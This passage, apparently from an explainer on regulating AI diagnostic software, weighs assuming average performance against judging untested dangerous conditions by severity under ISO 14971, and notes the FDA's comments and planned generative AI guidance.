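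None of the official rules described here requires proof on every condition, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a framework that considers how serious a wrong output would be. The practical disagreement is over what to assume when nobody has tested the software on a dangerous condition. One approach is to assume it performs as well there as it does on average, which lets the company sell it. The other is to judge the hazard by its severity, as ISO 14971 does when the probability is unknown, so the company has to find a safeguard or more evidence first. The second approach is easier to defend for diseases like spinal abscess, where a missed diagnosis can be catastrophic and the doctor may not catch the error. It would be excessive for the thousands of rare conditions where a miss does little harm or a later visit would correct it.

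The FDA has received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI this fiscal year.
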